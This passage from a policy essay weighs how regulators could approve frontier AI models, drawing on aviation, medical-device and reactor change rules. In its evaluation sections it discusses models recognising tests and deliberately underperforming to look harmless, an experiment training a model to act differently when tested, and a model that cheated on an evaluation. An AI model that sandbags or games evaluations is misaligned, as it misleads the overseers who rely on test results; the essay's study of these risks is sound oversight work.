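Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had similar trouble forecasting models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this faster trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. A regulator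 that used the November estimate in January would have expected task lengths to double by September. At the February rate, they would more than triple (2^(8/4.7) ≈ 3.25).

AISI is cautious about these figures because its suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and it had timed few people doing them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so those tasks could not measure how much better the next model was.

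The institute also has a simulated attack on a company network, similar to the one in the invented example. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average. By May, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

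If a regulator had adopted this attack as a test in January, with a limit of 1 success in 10, no model then available would have failed, and by May two would have. The criterion would have caught a real jump in ability. But the simulated network has no active defenders and setting off alarms carries no penalty, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. Once most new frontier models fail such a test, the regulator needs a harder one to find out which of them also threaten better-defended networks. AISI is building tests with active defences for this reason.

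Some tests also contain faults that take a long time to find. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that experts had screened. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct answers or required features that the problem had not mentioned. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

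About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so a model that solved all the others would have scored about 84 per cent. If a regulator had required 90 per cent, a model could have passed only by luck or by already knowing the answers.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Frontier models' success rate on the benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). The recommendation had lasted about five months, less than the time between application and release in the example.

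### Why a pass may not mean that a model is safe

A low score counts as a pass in a test for dangerous skills, and a model can score low just because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Drawing it out, with good instructions, suitable tools and enough time, is called elicitation. AISI limits each of its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over the years, and it acknowledges that this understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest tasks under the limit, but solved that task every time without it. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on the 32-step attack, and results were still improving at that point. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

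An early agreement should specify a budget close to what a serious attacker could spend. That figure will go out of date as models become cheaper to run, because the same money will buy more attempts.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that, given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

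Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, meaning likely to pursue aims its developer did not intend. The model had mentioned being tested too often for the evaluator to trust the results.

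The worry with an approval test is that a model will deliberately do badly to appear harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated to do better, so its behaviour isn't evidence of this. Li and colleagues could not rule out that some models had hidden how well they recognise tests, since their method relies on models answering honestly. They recommend publishing a test-recognition score with each safety result. A regulator with access to a model's internals could do more. In a 2025 experiment described in *A Calibrated Instrument*, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users.

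Test results can also mislead if a model was trained on the test material. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some SWE-bench tasks, which come from public code. In refusal tests such as China's, a model that has seen the questions can look safer than it is. In a hacking test, a model that remembers the solution will look more dangerous than it is, which will count against its developer.

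Weak elicitation, deliberate underperformance and checks that reject correct answers all lower a model's score. In a test for dangerous skills, a high score is therefore usually better evidence that the model has the skill than a low score is that it lacks it.

### Agreeing on a claim and leaving the evidence open

If tests become outdated this quickly, the regulator could agree in January on what the developer must show and leave the choice of evidence until later. A safety case, a structured argument of the kind OpenAI has introduced for its own models, works this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. Carmakers, health services and others have since adopted it too.

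The argument supports a main claim with smaller claims, each of which needs evidence and a reason why that evidence supports it. In the invented example, the main claim might be that releasing the model will not let criminals with ordinary skills take over a properly defended network. In January the developer expects to argue that the model lacks the skill to do this. If the July tests show that the model has the skill, the main claim agreed in January still applies, but the developer can argue instead that its classifiers will stop such criminals from using that skill, and submit the results of attempts to get past the classifiers.

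*Safety cases for frontier AI* suggested in 2024 that developers use safety cases to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further by calling for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability.

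Feakins and colleagues think much work on AI safety cases starts too late. It tends to focus on whether testers have found anything wrong just before release. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and a test flight is only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the system goes out of use. Otherwise it may become "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision somebody has already made. Their advice suits early agreement on the terms of approval, since a regulator could read an incomplete case during development and point out which evidence was missing.

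The weakness of a safety case is that someone has to decide when the argument is good enough. A developer can check a limit of 1 in 10 by counting successes, but one official might accept a safety case after two weeks of attacks on the classifiers while another might want two months. Feakins and colleagues ask who would decide which hazards the case must cover. They also point out that frontier AI has no established standards for deriving safety requirements, whereas a carmaker can use the international standard ISO 26262. British safety law often requires a company to reduce risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That rule is hard to apply when nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

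An approval regime would at least make a public regulator the judge instead of the developer. At present, even outside evaluators can depend on the developer. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR did not change its conclusions because of this review, but it warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

A developer that had agreed only on the main claim in January would therefore have gained very little. It would also need to agree on the list of hazards and on what would defeat each argument. For example, the two sides could agree that the argument that relies on classifiers fails if an independent team gets past the classifiers on a wide range of hacking tasks within four weeks. This is also a criterion, but if the argument fails, the developer can still try to support the claim in another way.

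### Public thresholds and secret tests

Tests stay useful for longer when developers cannot see the questions, but developers still need to know what result to aim for. Export controls partly solve this problem by combining public limits on encryption with classified assessments. De Mooy argues that an AI developer should similarly be able to predict, before training ends, whether officials will review its model.

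The easiest threshold to publish is computing power, which the developer knows before training starts. De Mooy would use it only to decide which models to examine, because a developer can arrange its training to stay below the threshold, and further training can add abilities with little extra computing power. She would combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities and give officials the authority to update the criteria.

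The comparison with export controls is less convincing for a pass mark. Anyone who counts the bits in an encryption key will get the same answer, but a model's success rate depends on the network it attacks. If the test network is secret, officials could make the "fewer than 1 in 10" limit harder to meet by choosing a network that is easier to break into.

The regulator could prevent this by publishing the scores of older models on the secret test. If developers can try an older model themselves and know that it succeeded in 4 runs out of 100, they have some idea of how good a model must be to succeed in 10. When the regulator replaced the test, it could run the same older models on the new one and set the pass mark at a similar level of ability. Schools do something similar when they adjust grade boundaries for a harder exam. The method would work as long as the older models succeeded often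 enough to compare.

Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Faults in SWE-bench Verified went uncorrected for 18 months even though anyone could read the test. A regulator with a secret test would need independent reviewers with security clearance, and some of them should know how to attack a real network.

In the United States, even the results of model assessments have become harder to see. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the June 2026 executive order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing them.

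### The January criterion in September

Suppose on 1 January the developer and the regulator agree that the model will pass if it succeeds in fewer than 10 per cent of 200 runs with safeguards off. They allow 10 million tokens per run. The simulated network has no active defenders, because nobody has yet built a simulated network that includes them. In July the model succeeds in 12 runs, or 6 per cent, and passes.

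In August the regulator repeats the test with 100 million tokens per run, which a criminal gang can now afford. The model succeeds in 50 runs, or 25 per cent. The July pass no longer means much, since it depended on a small budget. But the August result does not show that the model has reached the agreed threshold either, because that threshold is for a defended network and the test used an undefended one.

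Without a reopening condition, the regulator would have to accept the July result as proof that the developer had met the criterion, or look for another reason to refuse. With unlimited freedom to change the test, it could ask for a new one every time it felt uneasy. A suitable condition would let it replace the test, while leaving the harm and the threshold alone, on any of these grounds:

- the success rate exceeds 20 per cent with ten times the agreed budget;
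- the model scored lower because it recognised the test;
- a fault in the test could have changed the result.

The first ground applies here. The regulator gives its reasons in writing on 10 August and switches to a reserve test, which it began building in January and which adds active defenders. It has already run older models on the new network and published their scores. If the developer's model succeeds in 8 of 200 runs with the larger budget, it passes, and its release may be delayed by a week or two. If it succeeds in 40, the developer has to rely on its safeguards or hold the model back.

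The developer, too, should be able to use the condition about faults. It might discover that the simulated network exposes a password by mistake, letting an unskilled model win. But a rival's release of an equally dangerous model should not be a ground for reopening, because each company could then use the other's release to justify its own.

The condition would not help with a dangerous skill outside cybersecurity, for which the regulator would need something like aviation's special conditions. The condition is closer to the "substantial scientific issue" that lets the FDA set aside an agreed trial, but it sets out its main grounds as numbers and has a replacement test ready.

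### Evidence that could settle the dispute

All of this assumes that the threshold marks a real increase in danger, which remains uncertain. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an effort worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests. Either the tests miss something important that makes one model much more dangerous than the other, or the models are equally dangerous and the two companies' judgements need explaining.

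The best evidence would come from keeping the same threshold for several generations of models. A regulator could replace tests as they became outdated, run older models on the new tests to keep scores comparable, and record which models attackers used in serious incidents. If models above the threshold contributed to many more successful attacks than those below it, after allowing for how many people used each, the regulator would have good reason to agree the threshold early. If the scores bore no relation to the attacks, it would have little reason to hold developers to a threshold agreed early.

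Regulation would make it harder to study how much harm models above the threshold can do, because a regulator would restrict them before they could do much. Some evidence could come from models whose weights are already public. More could come from exercises in which people of ordinary skill attack the networks of volunteer companies, with and without a model's help.

*Certified Safe* recommends starting work on better tests and on the conditions for release well before an approval regime begins. The record of scores and incidents could also start then, but outsiders could check it only if agencies such as CAISI published their results.

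## How approvals survive changes to aircraft, medical devices and reactors

A test result applies only to the version tested, but the maker usually keeps changing the product for years after approval. If every change reopened the whole approval, the maker would put off improvements, including safety repairs. But without any review of changes, the maker could gradually replace the approved product with one that nobody had assessed. An aircraft that gained 3 per cent in weight ten times would end up 34 per cent heavier, though no single increase would look large.

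Aviation regulators sort changes by how much they alter the aircraft. The FDA lets medical device makers get a list of changes approved in advance. The NRC gives reactor operators a set of questions to answer before each change.

### When an aircraft may keep its old requirements

Until 2000, a company altering an approved aircraft could generally choose between the requirements in its existing certificate and those in force when it applied for the change, according to the old text of section 21.101 in eCFR. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) explains that the agency reformed this system because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones. Under the new version, known as the changed product rule, a change must meet the latest requirements unless it qualifies for an exception.

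The largest changes to an aircraft, which officials call "substantial", need a new type certificate. Under section 21.19 (eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* (2000)), these are changes in design, power, thrust or weight so extensive that they require a substantially complete investigation of whether the aircraft meets the regulations. For smaller changes, the company applies to amend its existing certificate, and the latest requirements are those in force when it applies, as for a new aircraft.

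The current text of section 21.101 in eCFR lets the company meet an older version of a requirement in any of these situations:

- the FAA finds that the change is not "significant";
- the change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question;
- meeting the latest version would add little to safety or would be impractical, for example because the cost would be out of proportion to the safety benefit.

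The company cannot use a version of the requirements older than the one in its existing certificate. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. In other cases, the FAA considers the change together with all relevant earlier changes and later revisions to the requirements.

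The European rule uses the same tests. In an example from the guidance in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a company proposes a 5 per cent increase in weight after earlier increases of 4 and 3 per cent, and EASA treats the proposal as an increase of about 12 per cent. EASA counts changes made since the company last brought the relevant requirements up to date, so a company cannot avoid new requirements by dividing a large change into small ones.

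EASA also separates minor changes from major ones. A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters to airworthiness, and an approved design organisation can approve it without asking EASA. New code for the most safety-critical software is normally a major change, unless it only alters a value within a range the company has already verified. For a major change, EASA sets the certification basis as it does for a new aircraft, under point 21.B.105 of its *Easy Access Rules for Initial Airworthiness*.

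The FAA's rule used to require the "changed product" to comply, but in 2012 the agency narrowed the wording to the "change and areas affected by the change". The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency had never intended companies to recertify the whole product and that the new wording matched its existing practice. The narrower wording can leave a gap, because a new system may depend on an unchanged part.

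### What the 737 MAX inherited

The Boeing 737 MAX had such a gap. Boeing applied to certify it on 30 June 2012 and received an amended certificate on 8 March 2017, less than four months before the application's five-year limit. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

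The FAA then asked for an outside review of how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) brought together specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, none of whom had worked on certifying the MAX for the FAA. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes a certification basis made up of requirements dating from 1967 to 2012, including a few that came into force after Boeing applied and that it chose to meet.

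For example, the MAX's cockpit warning systems met only parts of the latest requirement on alerting the crew, with some additional conditions in place of the rest. A second modern requirement, on whether trained pilots can safely use the cockpit equipment, depends on the first, so it could not apply in full either. But the aircraft's public data sheet gave the impression that the second requirement applied to the whole aircraft.

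The review team concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. FAA staff had no doubt at the time that the MAX qualified for an amended certificate. The team found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems and pilots interact. It also found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support newer safety improvements.

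### The late change to MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add a function called MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. MCAS could push the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

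Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres. During test flights, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to those conditions. Because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, Boeing raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, according to JATR. At that rate, the original version would have reached its limit in about 2 seconds, while the stronger version could keep moving the stabiliser for more than 9. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds of a malfunction, by which time the stabiliser would have moved only a little over 1 degree. This assumption rested on FAA guidance, and the review team could find no studies supporting it. The guidance came from test flights, in which pilots know which fault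 to expect. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to faults, even when they expected them.

The safety calculation was also generous. The probability of a "hazardous" MCAS failure had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing's assessment included a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000. The team did not consider this a standard way to meet the requirement, and thought the 1 in 1,000 figure came from a method for choosing test flights.

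The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but it received information about the system in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. After changing MCAS, Boeing did not update some of its certification documents or reconsider the assumptions in them. It also obtained the FAA's consent to leave MCAS out of the draft manual for pilots, and the FAA group responsible for training did not fully understand the system. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

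The FAA (2022) lists three of the safety issues that Boeing had to correct before the MAX could fly again. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS could also repeat its command after the pilot had countered it, and it could move the stabiliser too far.

### An old basis and an unreviewed change

The House committee's majority staff argued that the regulatory system must be fundamentally flawed if an aircraft that met the regulations could crash twice in five months. The staff relied on Boeing and the FAA for the claim that the MAX met the regulations. The review team was less sure that it did, and asked the FAA to check it again against three requirements. The inherited certification basis and the late change to MCAS were separate problems, so fixing one would not have fixed the other.

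If Boeing had needed a new type certificate for the MAX, the latest requirement on crew alerts would have applied in full, which might have helped pilots facing several warnings at once. But Boeing would still have applied in 2012 and strengthened MCAS years later. Some modern requirements already applied to the changed parts of the MAX, including the one on cockpit equipment, yet Boeing never assessed MCAS against it. The system-safety requirement was also in its latest version, but the FAA's guidance on it was out of date because the agency had not acted on expert recommendations from 2001. The same guidance would have applied to a completely new aircraft.

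The review team believed that if Boeing had kept the inherited basis but told the FAA's specialists everything about the stronger MCAS, the specialists would probably have required an issue paper, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The team already knew how the accidents had happened, which may make this discovery look easier than it would have been. Still, the failure to review the late change seems to have contributed more directly to the crashes than the age of the requirements did.

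The changed product rule did contribute through the sensor. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737 and formally counted as unaffected by any of the changes, including MCAS, even though MCAS depended on it. The team recommended extending the rule to "areas affecting a change", so that a company adding an automatic system would also have to examine the old parts that supply the system with information.

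### Reforms since the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can take control of important flight functions without a pilot's command. This addresses the unreviewed change more directly than applying newer requirements to old aircraft would have, but it still depends on manufacturers telling the truth.

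The Act also barred the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. When two remaining versions of the MAX were about to miss that deadline, Congress lifted it for them and required other safety improvements instead. The FAA updated its system-safety requirements in August 2024, more than 20 years after the experts' recommendations.

Reform of the changed product rule has been slower. Section 117 of the Act led the FAA to set up an advisory committee in April 2024, which reported that December. Its addendum, the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), came out on 8 July 2026, five and a half years after Congress passed the Act, and still recommended definitions of words such as "substantial" and "impractical".

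One recommendation would require companies to keep checking which areas a change affects as the project develops. This could have brought the stronger MCAS back for review. The committee also wants the FAA to address public notice and comment on exceptions for impractical requirements. Public comment could let outsiders challenge a claim that a safety improvement was too expensive, though manufacturers might object to disclosing their costs.

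To decide whether a change is substantial, the FAA would compare the resulting aircraft with a "reference type design". If that reference were an early version of the aircraft, a manufacturer would find it harder to use many moderate changes to avoid needing a new certificate. But a change in only one of design, power, thrust or weight would not count as substantial.

The committee also proposes that the FAA stop considering how much the requirements have changed when it decides whether an alteration is significant. This would simplify the decision but might weaken the rule, because a large gap between the old and current requirements would no longer count in favour of applying the current ones. The recommendations do not bind the FAA. In Europe, EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-04 (D)* (2024) also proposed revisions to the guidance on changed products.

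### Approving future changes to a medical device

AI software in medical devices can change much more often than an aircraft. A company may want to retrain its software on new scans several times a year, but the ordinary rules require a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets a company avoid those submissions with a predetermined change control plan.

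The device has to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get an inadequate product approved by promising to improve it later.

The FDA's final guidance on plans for changes to AI devices, published in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. One part, the description of modifications, lists the changes precisely enough for the company to test each one. It also specifies whether the software will update itself or staff will make the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A promise to "improve accuracy" would be too vague, but the FDA could assess a plan to retrain the software on scans from two more makes of scanner.

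The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails, the company should not release it under the plan.

In the impact assessment, the company compares the device with and without each change, sets out the benefits and risks, and explains how the protocol will control those risks. It also considers how the changes might affect each other and what their combined effect would be. The FDA can ask here whether changes that are acceptable individually might be unacceptable together.

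The FDA accepted a plan of this kind before section 515C existed, when it authorised Caption Guidance in February 2020. This AI software shows a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. In one trial, eight nurses without experience of heart ultrasound used it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged the pictures good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in 237 patients, and the size of the right ventricle in 222.

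Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company's plan allowed it to release a version retrained on more scans if at least 230 of 240 new patients had usable pictures of the left ventricle. If the original software had succeeded with 237, a version that succeeded with 234 could still be released, but one that succeeded with 225 could not. The pass mark should be fixed because, if each version only had to come within 3 patients of the previous one, five updates could each pass and still lower the result from 237 to 222.

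Changing the software to diagnose heart disease would almost certainly fall outside the plan, because the FDA generally expects planned changes to stay within the device's original intended use. Changing the plan itself, for example by lowering the pass mark, would usually require a new submission too. A change that isn't in the plan is subject to the ordinary test of whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

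Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. Under Section 515C, a competitor may compare its product only with the version of that earlier device that the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under the plan. Without this rule, a fault introduced in one company's update could become the standard for the next company's device.

These plans are limited because they cover only changes somebody has thought of. Boeing could have written one in 2012 for new cockpit software, but it learned only during test flights that it would need a stronger MCAS.

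### The questions for a reactor operator

Under the NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.59, a reactor's operator doesn't have to predict its changes. When it wants to alter the plant or its procedures, or run a test that its safety report does not describe, it first checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence. If so, it needs the NRC's approval. If not, it asks eight questions:

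- Would an accident that the safety report covers become more than minimally more frequent?
- Would important safety equipment become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
- Would the consequences of an accident become more than minimally worse?
- Would the consequences of an equipment malfunction become more than minimally worse?
- Could the change cause a new type of accident?
- Could important equipment malfunction with a new kind of result?
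- Would the change exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal casing around the fuel?
- Would the operator depart from the calculation methods that the safety report uses to show that the plant is safe?

If every answer is no, the operator can make the change without asking the NRC. It keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary, usually together with others, at least once every two years. If any answer is yes, it has to get a licence amendment first.

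The words "more than minimally" date from a 1999 revision. Under the earlier rule, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident might increase at all, so even trivial changes could require it. Industry guidance endorsed by the NRC defines some of the new terms numerically. For example, an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident can count as minimal if it is no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the present dose and the legal limit.

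Suppose the limit is 25 units and the present dose is 5. The operator could make a change that added 2 units, a tenth of the gap, and the next change could then add 1.8. After ten such changes the dose would be about 18, more than three times the original figure. The operator can therefore use up much of the safety margin in small steps, though the dose could never pass 25. The guidance sets lower ceilings for some accidents.

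The system depends on the operator correctly judging whether a change needs approval. By early 2011 Southern California Edison had replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant with a modified design that had hundreds more tubes. The company obtained licence amendments for some related operating limits but concluded under section 50.59 that the new design itself did not need one. In January 2012 a tube leaked a small amount of radioactive material, and inspectors found that many others had worn unusually fast. The plant never restarted. In 2014 the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had missed opportunities to question the company's evaluation.

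In a full review, the NRC would have examined the design before the company installed it, but that might not have saved the plant. The designer's computer model had underestimated how fast the steam would flow around the tubes, and the NRC's reviewers might have accepted the model.

### How the three systems compare

| | Aircraft | Medical device with a change plan | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change? | The company proposes a classification and the regulator decides; approved organisations can handle minor changes | The FDA approves the list in advance; the company decides whether a change fits it | The operator, subject to later inspection |
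| What is the basis? | The latest requirements, unless an exception allows older ones | The approved plan and its pass marks | The safety report, with updates, and the operating limits |
| What triggers a new approval? | A major change needs an amended certificate; a substantial one needs a new certificate | A change outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a new intended use | A "yes" to any of the eight questions, or a change to the operating limits |

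Aviation is the only one of the three systems in which a change routinely prompts a check on whether the requirements themselves are too old. A reactor operator compares a change with its plant's safety report, and a device maker compares it with its own plan. The NRC and the FDA have other powers to demand improvements, but an ordinary change does not automatically trigger that check.

In principle, the medical and nuclear methods would have caught the stronger MCAS. A plan that limited each stabiliser movement to 0.6 of a degree would not have covered 2.5 degrees, and an aircraft maker answering the NRC's questions should have recognised that a malfunction could now have a new kind of result. But somebody at the company would have had to recognise this, and Boeing's engineers had not reconsidered their assumptions about how pilots would respond.

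A numerical limit requires less judgement. If the FAA had required Boeing to report any increase in how far an automatic system could move the stabiliser, Boeing would not have needed to recognise the danger first. The FAA would also have received reports of some harmless changes, and would have needed enough specialists to read them.

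## What counts as a change to an approved AI model

Boeing had to rewrite software to strengthen MCAS, so it at least knew that it had changed something. But an AI model can become far more capable without any change to its weights, because its abilities also depend on the tools, computing power and know-how of the people using it. A regulator that required developers to report only their own updates would miss some of the most important changes.

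### Seven ways the risk can change

| Change after approval | Who controls it | What a regulator could see |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The developer | The developer's reports, or a mismatch between the live model's digital fingerprint and the approved one |
| Fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) by customers | The developer, if customers use its service; otherwise anyone with the weights | The developer's records, but nothing about private copies |
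| New tools or a new harness | The developer for its own products, customers for theirs | Public features, but few of the tools that customers build |
| More computation per answer | The developer sets limits, but customers can run the model many times | Published limits and prices |
| Altered safeguards | The developer | The share of forbidden requests that the public service refuses |
| Wider access | The developer, until it publishes the weights | Announcements and customer lists |
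| A newly discovered way of using the model | Nobody | Published research and incident reports, but not what criminals keep to themselves |

Changes to safeguards are among the easier ones to detect from outside, because an inspector can send the same thousand forbidden requests every week and count the refusals. Further training is harder to detect because a retrained model may answer ordinary questions as before, so an inspector would need access to the developer's servers to check the model's fingerprint.

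### How much a harness can matter

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs it, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can still use its earlier work.

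The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At the maximum reasoning setting, the Provider Adapter added about 36 percentage points. It also cut the cost of the run from $26,098 to $17,332, so a cap on customers' spending would not have prevented the increase. Raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum added 45 points on the Standard harness but almost nothing on the Provider Adapter. A regulator who measured the effect of extra computation on one harness therefore could not assume it would be the same on another.

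OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record instead raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT, so the lower score came from a setup that its ordinary customers did not have.

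Companies other than the developer can build harnesses too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that the company's open-source harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95 per cent, compared with an earlier 30.16 per cent. Strands Agents is advertising its own product, so an independent tester should repeat the result before anyone relies on it. If the result is confirmed, a company that did not develop the model more than tripled its score.

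A model may extend its own harness. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs, Astra built a new set of tools for each game, including search programs and a maze solver. A list of the developer's updates would not include those tools.

The harness could have a much smaller effect on a hacking test than on puzzle games, particularly if the testers already use one with a good memory. But a long attack on a network also requires the attacker to remember what has worked, so a regulator would be unwise to assume that the harness makes little difference.

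### Approving a model or a system

A regulator can approve either a model (the weights) or a system (one combination of weights, harness, settings and safeguards). If it tested Astra only on the Standard harness and then approved the weights for every use, it would know very little about the product customers received. If it approved only the tested system, the developer would need another review whenever it improved the harness, perhaps every few weeks.

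The regulator could test the model and the system separately. The model test would measure dangerous skills with the safeguards off, using the strongest harness the regulator could find and ample computation. The system test would check whether the safeguards and access limits hold in the product the developer plans to sell. The developer could then change its harness fairly freely, as long as the model test had used one at least as good.

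This approach is strict on developers whose products are limited. A model that customers can use only to summarise documents might fail because of what it can do with hacking tools that those customers never get. The developer should be able to ask for approval of the narrower system instead, on condition that nobody outside the company can connect other tools.

The EU's voluntary code of practice deals with this partly through a safety margin. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to allow for improvements in capability after the assessment and for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. Signatories also accept that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software others may build the model into and the computing resources available when it runs. The code lets the developer set the size of the margin. Judging by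 the ARC-AGI-3 results, a few percentage points may not be enough.

### What existing laws count as a change

Under EU guidance, whether a change creates a new model depends on who makes it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same one from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, however much its own developer retrains it. The developer's duties continue throughout, so it cannot escape them by renaming an update.

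A company that modifies another company's model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as the original training. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training used, and the model is in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

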